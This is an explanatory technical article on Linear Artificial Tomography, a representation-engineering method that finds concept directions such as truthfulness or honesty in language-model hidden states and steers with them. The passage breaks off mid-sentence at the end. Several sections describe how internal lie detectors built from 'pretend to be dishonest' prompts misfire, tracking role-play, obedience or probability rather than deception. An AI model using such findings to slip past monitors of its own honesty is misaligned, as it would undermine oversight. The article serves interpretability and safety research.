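# Linear Artificial Tomography: finding concept directions in language models and steering with them

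## What LAT does and the ideas it rests on

Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) finds a direction, among the numbers a language model computes internally, that tracks a chosen concept such as truthfulness or a behaviour such as lying. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as the baseline method of the wider approach the paper is named after. Representation engineering reads and changes a model's internal states directly, whereas other approaches reword the prompt or retrain the model. LAT returns a single list of numbers, the reading vector. Researchers can use it to measure how strongly the concept registers in the text the model is processing. They can also add it to the internal states while the model runs, to push the output towards the concept or away from it. Both uses need access to those states, so outsiders can apply LAT to models whose weights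 are public but not to models they can reach only through a chat window.

### Hidden states

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer keeps the list it receives and adds an update to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, split the update into two parts:

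*hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention update + MLP update*

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then updates each token's list separately. This produces one list per token per layer, called a hidden state or activation. A 20-token sentence in a 40-layer model produces 800 hidden states. Each contains 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and several thousand in larger models.

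Attention lets the hidden state of a late token carry information from earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. The last token is therefore a natural place to look for something like an overall judgement of a passage. LAT records hidden states at that token by default when the target is a concept.

### Directions and scores

If a hidden state had only two numbers, it would be a point on graph paper, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is also an arrow, usually of length 1, such as v = (0.8, 0.6). A hidden state's score along v is its dot product with v, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The state (3, 1) scores 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0, while (−1, 2) scores −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the first lies much further along v. The calculation is the same for hidden states with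 thousands of numbers.

The score measures only a hidden state's position along v, so two hidden states with equal scores can differ in every other respect. Moving the point (3, 1) at right angles to v, to (2.4, 1.8), leaves its score at 3.0. Adding 2v to (3, 1) instead gives (4.6, 2.2), which scores 5.0. For a direction of length 1, adding c times v raises the score by exactly c, so one vector can in principle be used both to measure and to steer.

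### Principal component analysis

By default, LAT finds v with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If the points on the graph paper form a long, thin, tilted cloud, the first principal component runs along the cloud's long axis. PCA uses only the points' coordinates, so nobody has to label which points stand for true statements and which for false ones.

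LAT runs PCA on differences between hidden states because PCA on the hidden states themselves can find a direction that tracks something other than the intended concept. Suppose there are four topics, each with a true statement and a false one, and that topic shifts a hidden state far left or right while truth shifts it slightly up or down. PCA then returns the horizontal direction, which tracks topic. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other cancels the topic and leaves short vertical arrows, some pointing up and some down depending on which statement came first. PCA on these arrows returns the vertical direction, which tracks truth.

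If the paired statements differ in length as well as truth, and length moves the points more, the first component will follow length instead of truth. PCA also cannot determine which end of the component means "true", so someone must supply at least a few labelled examples to fix the sign.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that many concepts, including truthfulness, have a direction to find. The arithmetic above does not guarantee this. In Barez and colleagues' version, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction. A hidden state's dot product with that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first use of the direction measurement and the second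 intervention.

The idea comes from word vectors, an older technique that assigned one list of numbers to each word. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the standard example, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", which suggests that a single direction represents gender across different words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model's hidden state as having a position along thousands of directions at once. The Matterhorn, for example, might produce high scores for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps for "Matterhorn" as well.

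*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) presents a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction in which the training objective and gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, together favour linear representations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that much of a network's computation consists of multiplying by matrices and adding constants, and these operations can handle features that lie along straight lines with little distortion. Both arguments make linear representations likely in general, but they don't show that any particular concept has one.

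How much LAT needs depends on how strongly one states the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which directions represent all the features a network uses, from a weak version, on which they represent some. If the strong version held, one could write any hidden state h as a weighted sum of feature directions,

*h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …*

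where each φ is a direction and each α the strength of that feature for the input at hand. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* calls a demanding form of this claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Days of the week are a well-known counterexample, since models arrange them in a circle. A single score flattens the circle onto a line, and days from opposite arcs land close together.

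LAT needs only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, and only for the concept under study. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that evidence that one feature is linear is not enough to show that another is. A researcher who has found a good direction for truth has therefore learned little about whether power-seeking has one, and must test it separately. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a "useful approximation", which seems right here, since LAT uses it as a working assumption and tests it in each application.

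Even where concepts do have directions, those directions may overlap. A sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a hidden state has room for only as many as it has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than this by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the resulting problem as interference between features. For LAT, this would mean that a truthfulness score picks up traces of unrelated features, and that pushing along the truthfulness direction slightly changes those features too.

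Karlekar and colleagues also note that a direction learned from one style of prompt or one dataset often fails in another. They suggest that the direction may have captured something that merely accompanied the concept in the training examples, or that the model may encode the concept differently in different settings. Better data could fix the first problem, but the second limits what any single vector can do.

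### Brain imaging and the top-down approach

Tomography refers to imaging methods, such as CT scanning, that show the inside of a body without opening it. Zou and colleagues model LAT on neuroimaging and call one run a "LAT scan". In a typical brain-imaging study, an experimenter gives a volunteer a task that should engage some mental function, records the volunteer's brain activity, and looks for the pattern that distinguishes this task from a comparison task. LAT does the same with a language model, recording its internal activations instead of brain activity.

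The paper also draws on a dispute in neuroscience about what to study. The view named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington holds that cognition results from connections between individual neurons, and explains it by tracing circuits. The view named after the physicist John Hopfield holds that cognition results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, which can be studied without first mapping the connections. Zou and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into neurons and circuits, on Sherrington's side and call it bottom-up. They place representation engineering on Hopfield's side and call it top-down.

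They give three arguments for working top-down. First, finding circuits takes a lot of manual labour. Second, one could in principle understand a computer program from its assembly code, but that is seldom the useful level, and they think the same holds for high-level properties such as honesty. Third, they consider a purely circuit-based account incompatible with experiments in which networks kept working after researchers removed entire layers. The third argument is the weakest, since the networks could equally have kept working because their circuits have backups.

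The two approaches have also grown closer since 2023. As Barez and colleagues explain in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so mechanistic researchers now also look for directions and other features spread across many neurons. The survey includes a section on representation engineering. The two still address different questions. A LAT direction can show that information about honesty is available at a certain layer, but explaining how the model computed that information still requires something like a circuit.

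### Forerunners, and what LAT added

Most of LAT's parts existed before it. PCA on hidden states goes back at least to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used it to follow a small recurrent network through a sentence word by word. The four closest relatives are more recent:

- **Linear probes.** Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a simple classifier on labelled examples at each layer of an image network, and compared these probes to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing the model.
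- **Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).** Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, dispensed with the labels by answering each question both "Yes" and "No" and searching for a direction that gives the two answers opposite truth values.
- **Inference-Time Intervention.** Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used labelled answers to find the attention heads (the parallel units within attention) that best separate true from false, and shifted their outputs towards truth as the model wrote.
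- **Activation Addition.** Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations for one short prompt from those for another, "Love" minus "Hate" for instance, and added the difference to the model's activations on new text.

CCS is the method most similar to LAT. Burns and colleagues also tried a variant that took the differences between the hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" versions and kept the top principal component. LAT uses nearly the same calculation, so the calculation is not what is new about it.

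One addition is the task template, a fixed wording placed around every stimulus. Given only a statement, a model could compute many different things about it. Zou and colleagues therefore ask the model to "consider the amount of" a concept, such as truthfulness, in the text that follows, and end the prompt just where the model would have to give its answer. They also extend the method from concepts, which a model can judge, to functions, which it carries out. For a function such as honesty, they run the same material under two instructions, one that asks for the behaviour and one that does not.

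LAT also works by default on examples without labels. Zou and colleagues value this because human labels carry human biases, and because people could not reliably label concepts that a model understood better than they did. However, labels are still used to fix the sign of the vector and to choose a layer. With functions, the person who writes "honest" into one instruction and "dishonest" into the other also supplies the contrast by hand, even if no single example has a label.

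The framework also combines reading and control, and applies them to topics from emotion to power-seeking. Li and colleagues had already noted that it was unclear whether the directions CCS finds cause anything or merely correlate with how a model processes truth. Changing the hidden states along a direction and observing the output is a way to find out. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that grew up around these methods, keeps the division into reading and control and calls LAT a foundational technique for reading.

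### The three steps and the two uses

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Design the stimulus and task. The researcher collects texts that vary in the concept, or instructions that do and do not call for the behaviour, and places them in a template.
2. Collect neural activity. The model processes each text, and the researcher stores the hidden states at chosen tokens and layers.
3. Construct a linear model. The researcher pairs up the hidden states, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and runs PCA on the differences. The first principal component is the reading vector.

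Other linear methods can replace PCA in the third step, such as a probe trained on labels or the difference between the average hidden states of positive and negative examples.

One reads a concept by taking the dot product of the vector with the hidden state of a new text. To steer the model, one multiplies the vector by a coefficient that sets the strength and adds the result to the hidden states as the model runs. A vector that works for reading may not work for steering, because a useful score only has to vary with the concept, while steering works only if the model's later layers use the hidden state's component along the vector.

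## Writing the stimuli and choosing which tokens to record

LAT derives a reading vector from differences between hidden states, so the vector can track only what varied among the stimuli, which may be an accidental difference such as length. Many of the problems since found with LAT's honesty vectors seem to come from unintended differences of this kind.

### Concept templates and function templates

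To study a concept, a researcher collects texts that contain different amounts of it and places each in a template that asks about it. The general template of Zou and colleagues starts with "Consider the amount of X in the following", followed by the stimulus, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of X is", where X is the concept. The researcher runs the model on the prompt once, without generating a completion, and stores the hidden states at the point where the next token would have to be a judgement.

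To study a function, the researcher runs the same text twice, once with an experimental prompt that asks for the behaviour and once with a reference prompt that asks for its absence or opposite. The text goes into the model's reply, as though the model had written it. Zou and colleagues use chat models for this because the method depends on the model following the instruction.

| Target | Kind | Wording before the stimulus | Stimulus | Wording after it |
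|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Concept | "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" | A question and an answer | "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" |
| Utility | Concept | "Consider the happiness in the following scenario" | A short scenario | "The happiness of the scenario is" |
| Honesty | Function | "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or "a dishonest person" | A true statement, as the model's reply | None |

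The utility template uses the word "happiness", which is plainer and means roughly the same thing. Such word choices are part of the design, since the model responds to the word rather than the researcher's definition.

The two kinds of template can give different vectors for a concept such as power. The concept template is a question about how much power a scenario contains, and the function template is an instruction to pretend to be "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one. A model can recognise power in a story about a general without being inclined to seek it, and Zou and colleagues found that the function template better tracked the model's own inclination.

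They also tested whether the concept template is needed, using pairs of scenarios from the utility task in ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. One scenario in each pair has higher utility than the other. Accuracy fell greatly when they removed the template and gave the model only the scenarios. However, removing the template both removes the question and moves the last token from just before the answer to the end of the scenario, which is often just a full stop. A neutral closing phrase of the same length would have separated the two effects.

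Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, give some evidence that naming the concept isn't always essential. They fitted the vector on prompts containing only a programming task and a piece of code, and named correctness only in the prompts they scored afterwards. The resulting direction still picked out correct code better than the model's own output probabilities did. Their pairs were closely matched, which may have partly made up for leaving out the question that names the concept elsewhere.

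### Which hidden states to keep

For a concept, the recorded set contains one hidden state per stimulus at each layer:

*A_c = { Rep(M, T_c(sᵢ))[−1] : sᵢ in S }*

Here S is the set of stimuli, T_c(sᵢ) is stimulus sᵢ inside the template for concept c, and Rep(M, …) returns model M's hidden states for every token of the prompt. The index −1 selects the last token's hidden states.

For a function f, each stimulus is a pair of an instruction qᵢ and a response aᵢ, and the researcher records every token of the response. Writing aᵢᵏ for the response cut off after token k, and |aᵢ| for its full length, the two sets are

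*A_f⁺ = { Rep(M, T_f⁺(qᵢ, aᵢᵏ))[−1] : (qᵢ, aᵢ) in S, 0 < k ≤ |aᵢ| }*

and A_f⁻, which is the same with the reference prompt in place of the experimental one. Fifty concept stimuli therefore give 50 hidden states per layer, while fifty responses of 20 tokens give 1,000 per layer on each side. One pass over the full response is enough to collect them, because in a decoder (a model that generates text from left to right) later tokens cannot affect earlier ones.

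The difference arises because a model evaluates a concept once, at the end of the question, but has to maintain a behaviour such as lying as it produces each token.

For honesty, researchers usually drop the last five tokens of the response. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the example "The blue whale is the…". At that point the text doesn't show whether the statement will be true, so any difference between the two runs must come from the instruction. Once the word "largest" is added, the hidden states also carry information about the fact itself.

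For concepts, the token that names the concept is a viable alternative to the last token. It has to be the mention in the closing line, after the stimulus, because activations at the opening mention can't contain information about text that comes later. On the utility task, Zou and colleagues got high accuracy from the token "happiness" in the middle layers and from the last token in the middle and later layers.

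A test with misleading prompts gives a reason to reconsider using the last token by default. The researchers computed directions from ordinary prompts, then added a sentence to the test prompts in which the user guesses at the answer and says they are curious what the model thinks. Chat models tend to agree with such guesses. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both models split "truthfulness" into three tokens.

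| Token recorded | 7B, ordinary | 7B, misleading | 70B, ordinary | 70B, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truth" | 52.0 | 49.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| "ful" | 52.4 | 51.8 | 60.4 | 56.6 |
| "ness" | 43.9 | 43.6 | 61.8 | 49.9 |
| Last token | 53.9 | 37.9 | 64.3 | 58.1 |

In the 7B model, the last token loses 16 points and "ful" loses less than one. A plausible explanation is that the last token's hidden state is already shifting towards predicting the next word, so it reflects the model's tendency to agree with the user, while the concept token stays closer to an assessment of the text. The 7B model's results on the utility task fit this explanation. The last token fell from 79.2% to 67.8%, while "happiness" fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%.

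The pattern is less clear in the 70B results, where "truth" and the last token lose about the same share of their accuracy and "ness" loses more than either. Using the concept token is therefore too simple a rule. Storing extra tokens adds almost no overhead, so it makes sense to record the last token and every piece of the concept word, then choose between them by testing on a small set of misleading prompts.

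### Pairs, sample size and labels

LAT takes the difference between the hidden states of two stimuli, so the researcher has to decide which stimuli to pair. The texts in a matched pair differ only in the concept. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?", answered once with "Paris" and once with "Marseille". A random pair consists of two texts that are next to each other in a shuffled list.

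Matched pairs are better where they are available, because subtraction removes whatever the two texts share. Zou and colleagues report more consistent results when the concept varies more within each pair, but they also found that random pairs, which need no labels, are often good enough. If a concept is either present or absent, many random pairs won't differ in it. For example, in a balanced set of true and false statements, about half of all random pairs will contain two true statements or two false ones, and their differences will have nothing to do with truth. For the concept of power, the researchers gave up random pairing and paired scenarios that were far apart in the dataset's human rankings, which gave vectors that generalised better.

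They recommend 5 to 128 pairs, which is very few for vectors with thousands of numbers. For TruthfulQA they tried three sources of stimuli:

- fifty examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions
- five question-and-answer examples that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote itself, on request, with varying degrees of truthfulness
- the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer from the same model.

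The five self-generated examples did at least as well as the fifty from the benchmark. In the 7B model, their accuracy also varied less over 15 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points against 4.0. However, the ARC trials drew fresh examples each time, which by itself would add variation. Self-generated text avoids human annotators' biases, but it can contain the model's own habits, such as writing false answers in a more elaborate style.

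Later work mostly uses more data. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that most papers use between 100 and 1,000 samples and that more usually helps. It makes no general recommendation because the number depends on the model, the concept and the method. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering improved as its datasets grew, even though the average difference between positive and negative examples shrank. This suggests putting more effort into collecting pairs than into making each one extreme. That is in slight tension with the finding about power, though that finding concerns reading rather than steering.

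Testing whether the vector has converged is more useful than using a fixed number of stimuli. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* analyses how steering vectors converge and reports that convergence reflects how well the target behaviour can be steered.

Zou and colleagues' procedure needs a few labels to set the sign of the vector and choose the layer, although they call it unsupervised. For TruthfulQA, they did both with 25 labelled ARC questions, five further generated examples, or the same six sample questions again. The choice of layer matters a good deal. With the six sample questions, the 13B model scored 54.2% at the layer chosen with the labels and 64.2% at the best layer.

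Choosing the stimuli can also require labels. The honesty vector uses only true statements from a true/false dataset by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, so someone had to label the statements as true or false first. This supervision is small, but it weakens the argument that LAT could extract concepts that people cannot label.

### What else the stimuli can carry

With so few stimuli, an accidental feature can dominate the result. If three of five true answers mention a place and none of the false ones do, the largest shared difference may be about places rather than truth. Zou and colleagues say that a small fraction of their runs scored well below average because the random sample contained superficial features that the first principal component captured. Resampling reveals the problem, since a feature specific to one sample rarely recurs in the next.

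If another feature accompanies the concept throughout the stimulus set, more data won't separate the two. J. Levy's *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* (2024) found several such features in an honesty vector for Mistral-7B, built with Zou and colleagues' method. The detector responded to lies, but also to fiction, negative answers, and correct code and reasoning. It responded fairly weakly to an arithmetic problem about ten dollars, but more strongly when the dollars were changed to "qubiots". Levy suggests that it detected whenever the model was doing something other than recalling facts, which is one way lying differs from stating a fact.

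Levy tried to repair the vector by adding pairs of fiction and lies, with fiction in the honest position. PCA then failed completely because the many differences between fiction and one-line lies outweighed everything else. A probe trained on labels learned to ignore fiction but still reacted to reasoning. So adding varied material to a LAT set can make the vector worse unless the two halves of each new pair are closely matched.

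Probability is another feature that accompanies truth, since models usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separated the two by grouping questions by whether the model already favoured the correct or the wrong answer. For each group, it averaged the difference between correct and wrong answers over 80 question pairs. Both resulting vectors ran from wrong to correct, but they pointed in opposing directions in the projection it studied. These were mean differences, not LAT vectors, but a LAT set in which the true answer is always the likelier one also fails to separate truth from probability.

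The answer words can also distort the vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Vectors built from the model's correct and incorrect answers captured a preference for a label rather than any reasoning when the errors fell mostly in one class. Vectors from PCA had the same fault. The paper's remedies include balancing the examples by class and swapping the labels in the template.

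The most serious objection is to the word "pretend" in the honesty template. A model that pretends to be dishonest is obeying its user and deceiving nobody, so the resulting direction might represent role-playing.

In a 2026 study, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 detectors on such pairs of instructions, varying the wording, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. The proportions were similar in Llama 3.3 70B. The study used probes trained on labels instead of PCA, but the same kind of stimuli as LAT. The wording of the two instructions therefore deserves most of the time spent building an honesty vector.

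The default wording did badly when the model was playing a role. In one case, the model acted as a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The default detector flagged the answer as deceptive, while a detector built from instructions about outright lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. Their analysis shows that the instruction matters far more than the facts, but that would also be true if the detectors tracked role-play or obedience.

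von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested those alternatives directly, with the LAT honesty vector among their detectors. They had three models answer questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. At first each answer kept its own prompt, so a detector could succeed merely by noticing the character. Then the researchers placed both answers under the character's prompt. In a separate test of obedience, the instructions demanded a number in square brackets, and the detector had to compare a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

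| Model | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Correct but disobedient against wrong but obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.931 | 0.547 | 0.026 |

The model may not have produced the character's answers in the second column itself, so the researchers also placed both answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt. Most detectors' scores recovered, but the LAT vector's score on Llama dropped further, to 0.602. Its score falls whichever prompt the two answers share, so part of the original 0.921 came from the prompt rather than the answer.

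The last column is even worse, probably because of the design of the honesty stimuli. Every statement in them is true, so it obeys the instruction to "pretend you're an honest person" and breaks the instruction to pretend to be "a dishonest person". Honesty and obedience therefore vary together perfectly. Leaving out the last five tokens partly hides this pattern, but evidently not enough. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided the problem in their own detector by adding questions with an instruction to always answer "No" (or "Yes") even though that answer is wrong, and then supplying both answers. That detector, a probe trained on labels, scored 0.976 on Llama with both answers under the character's prompt.

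### A worked set for truthfulness

Take truthfulness as a concept, which avoids the "pretend" instruction altogether. The set below is an illustration that combines the precautions above.

A stimulus set for truth can consist of 100 questions on several topics, each with one true and one false answer. Half the questions have short answers of the same kind and similar length, such as "Paris" and "Marseille" for the capital of France, or "island" and "lake" for the meaning of the Spanish word *isla*. The other half are yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" and "Can dogs breathe underwater?" "No" is the true answer to half of these, so neither negation nor the answer words predict truth.

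Every question and answer goes into the truthfulness template. Fifty questions are for computing the vector, 25 for choosing the sign, layer and token, and 25 for a final test. The two answers to each question form a pair, and the order within each pair is shuffled. Activations are recorded at every layer for the last token and for the three tokens that make up "truthfulness" in the closing line.

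Comparing the lengths of the true and false answers, and searching for words that appear on only one side, can reveal some faults before any model runs. These checks matter most for generated stimuli. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) had GPT-4o write 500 contrasting word lists for each pair of terms, but kept only about 165 after automatic filters for repeated words, giveaway word forms and other faults. It also had to drop one filter that rejected near-synonyms, because it removed "truthful" as a clue for honesty.

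The remaining checks need a vector:

- **Resampling.** Compute the vector from several random halves of the 50 questions. If the directions or their accuracy differ widely, the set is too small or an accidental feature has taken over.
- **New topics.** Leave one topic out of the computation and test on it.
- **Probability.** Collect questions on which the model favours the wrong answer, and score the two answers. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the vector follows likelihood.
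- **Obedience.** Add an instruction to answer "No" to questions whose true answer is "Yes", and the reverse. Again, a score below 0.5 shows what the vector is really tracking.
- **Misleading prompts.** Insert a user's wrong guess and compare the recorded tokens.
- **Unrelated text.** Score fiction, correct code, simple reasoning and opinions. If correct code scores as low as false answers do, the vector reflects more than truthfulness.

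If the vector fails the obedience check, adding such questions to the 50 may not be enough if the vector is still fitted with PCA. Suppose that truth and obedience shift the hidden states at right angles to each other, and that they agree in half of the pairs and conflict in the other half. PCA then returns whichever shift is larger, which could still be obedience. Subtracting the average hidden state for false answers from the average for true answers cancels obedience out and leaves truth, but this requires labelling every stimulus.

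## Computing the reading vector

LAT computes the reading vector from the stored hidden states with a short calculation that doesn't require running the model again. The result depends heavily on which member of each pair the researcher subtracts from the other. If the researcher always subtracts the negative example from the positive one, PCA can remove the concept in its first step, when it subtracts the mean of the differences.

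### The algorithm

Zou and colleagues give the full procedure in an appendix. The researcher starts with n pairs of hidden states, aᵢ and bᵢ, from one layer and proceeds as follows.

1. Subtract within each pair to get dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ.
2. Divide each difference by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Run PCA on the scaled differences and keep the first principal component, v.
4. Use labels to choose between v and −v.
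5. Repeat for every layer.

PCA starts by subtracting the average of the differences from each of them. If xᵢ is a scaled difference and x̄ is the average, it then uses the covariance matrix

*C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ*

Each term in the sum is an outer product, a square table of the products of every pair of entries in a vector. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, and the first principal component is the v that makes this variance largest.

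The principal component is always a weighted sum of the centred differences. A hidden state in LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, but with five pairs the component must lie in a subspace of at most four. This is why accidental features can dominate the component when the set of pairs is small.

Step 2 limits this by giving every pair the same weight. Without it, PCA weights each difference by its squared length. For example, if six of eight pairs differ by (1, 0), the concept, and the other two differ by (0, 3), perhaps because of odd formatting, then reversing half of each group makes the average zero and gives mean squares of 0.75 and 2.25 along the two axes. PCA then returns the formatting direction. If each difference is first scaled to length 1, the mean squares are 0.75 and 0.25, and PCA returns the concept direction. The formula in the main text of Zou and colleagues' paper omits the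 scaling, so replications that follow it can get different vectors from those that follow the appendix.

The appendix also describes the sign confusingly, as if it depended on the individual stimulus. The rule is clearer in panda-guard's source code for *rep_readers* (2024), which its developers adapted from Zou and colleagues' repository. The program counts how often the positive text gets the highest score in its group and how often it gets the lowest. If the lowest is more common, the program reverses v. Each layer therefore has a single sign, and the labels don't affect the axis itself.

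The sign has to be chosen separately for each layer because PCA may return v at one layer and something close to −v at the next. A researcher who steered at both layers without checking the signs would push the model towards the concept at one layer and away from it at the other.

### Why half the differences must be reversed

Suppose that the researcher always subtracts the negative example from the positive one. Each difference then consists of a part that all the pairs share and a part specific to the pair:

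*dᵢ = μ + eᵢ*

Each difference is μ + eᵢ, where μ is the average difference and the eᵢ average to zero. If the pairs are well designed, μ mostly represents the concept. PCA subtracts μ, then finds the direction in which the eᵢ vary most. In the ideal case, every difference equals μ, so every eᵢ is zero and PCA has no direction to find.

The formula that Zou and colleagues give for functions avoids this by reversing every other difference:

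*{ (−1)ⁱ (A_f⁺⁽ⁱ⁾ − A_f⁻⁽ⁱ⁾) }*

The formula for concepts has no such factor. It doesn't need one if the order within each pair is random, since the positive text then comes first about half the time. This is why the order is shuffled in the truthfulness set described earlier.

To see what the reversal does, multiply each difference by a sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and let m be the average of the results. The covariance matrix of any set of vectors is the average of their outer products minus the outer product of their average, so

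*covariance of the signed differences = (1/n) Σ (sᵢdᵢ)(sᵢdᵢ)ᵀ − mmᵀ*

Since sᵢ² = 1, the signs disappear from the first term, which is simply the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ. That average equals C + μμᵀ, where C is now the covariance of the unsigned differences. Therefore

*covariance of the signed differences = C + μμᵀ − mmᵀ*

With every sign positive, m equals μ and the last two terms cancel, leaving C alone. If the signs are balanced so that m is close to zero, μμᵀ survives. The variance along a unit vector v is then

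*vᵀCv + (v·μ)²*

and the second term rewards directions that line up with the average difference.

LAT can find an axis without labels for which text in each pair is positive, provided that m is small, because reversing a pair changes dᵢ to −dᵢ but leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged. With random signs and differences of length 1, the expected squared length of m is 1/n, which is 0.02 for 50 pairs but 0.2 for five. In very small sets, the vector may therefore depend noticeably on the shuffle. Including every difference twice, once in each order, makes m exactly zero.

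Subtracting the average difference deletes truth in some designs, but it isolates truth in Contrast-Consistent Search, the earlier method that pairs each question with both a "Yes" and a "No" answer. There, the part the differences share comes from the words themselves, and truth is in the part that varies, because "Yes" is correct for some questions and wrong for others. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, an Alignment Forum post, explains that the method deliberately subtracts the averages of the "Yes" and "No" groups, and reports that PCA on the resulting differences works almost as well as the original search.

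### A worked example

Take four positive-minus-negative differences with two numbers each:

*(3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 1), (3, −1)*

The concept is on the first axis, where every pair shifts by 3. The second axis contains unrelated variation. The average is (3, 0), and subtracting it gives

*(0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 1), (0, −1)*

The variance is 0 along the first axis and (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 along the second, so plain PCA returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the concept direction.

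Now reverse the last two differences:

*(3, 2), (3, −2), (−3, −1), (−3, 1)*

The average is (0, 0), so PCA subtracts nothing. The mean squares are 9 and 2.5, and PCA returns (1, 0), the concept direction. The 9 comes from μμᵀ. Reversing every other difference, as the published formula does, would leave a small average on the second axis and give variances of 9 and 0.25, so PCA would still return (1, 0). Scaling to unit length doesn't change the result either.

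Plain PCA can still find the concept direction if the pairs differ in how strongly they express the concept, because centring removes only the average difference. For example, the differences (1, 0.5), (5, −0.5), (1, −0.5) and (5, 0.5) have variances of 4 and 0.25 after centring, so plain PCA correctly returns the first axis. This probably explains why people have obtained usable vectors from software that subtracts the average. However, a better-matched set of pairs can produce a worse vector, because a more uniform shift leaves less variation along the concept direction.

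Balanced signs are not a complete cure, because PCA can still follow a larger unrelated shift, as in the earlier case of truth and obedience. Consider

*(3, 4), (3, −4), (3, 4), (3, −4)*

Every difference has length 5, so scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), twice each. After reversing the last two, the average is zero and the mean squares are 0.36 and 0.64. LAT returns the second axis, although all four pairs agree about the first. The mean difference is (3, 0), which points exactly along the concept. (Reversing every other difference would have rescued LAT here by luck, because the second numbers happen to alternate too and PCA would have subtracted them. Shuffling a larger set makes such luck unlikely.)

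In general, if the concept's axis is uncorrelated with the others, LAT finds it only when the square of the average shift plus the variance along that axis exceeds the variance along every other axis. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since a thousand copies of these four pairs would give the same 0.36 and 0.64. The mean difference improves with more data because unrelated variation averages out. If the second number were +4 or −4 at random, its average over 100 pairs would typically be about 0.4, compared with 3 for the concept, so the mean difference would point about 8 degrees away from the concept's axis.

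### What the mean difference optimises

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best steering vector in one specific sense. They look for the single vector v that, when added to the hidden states of negative examples, brings each as close as possible to its positive partner. The quantity to minimise is the average squared error

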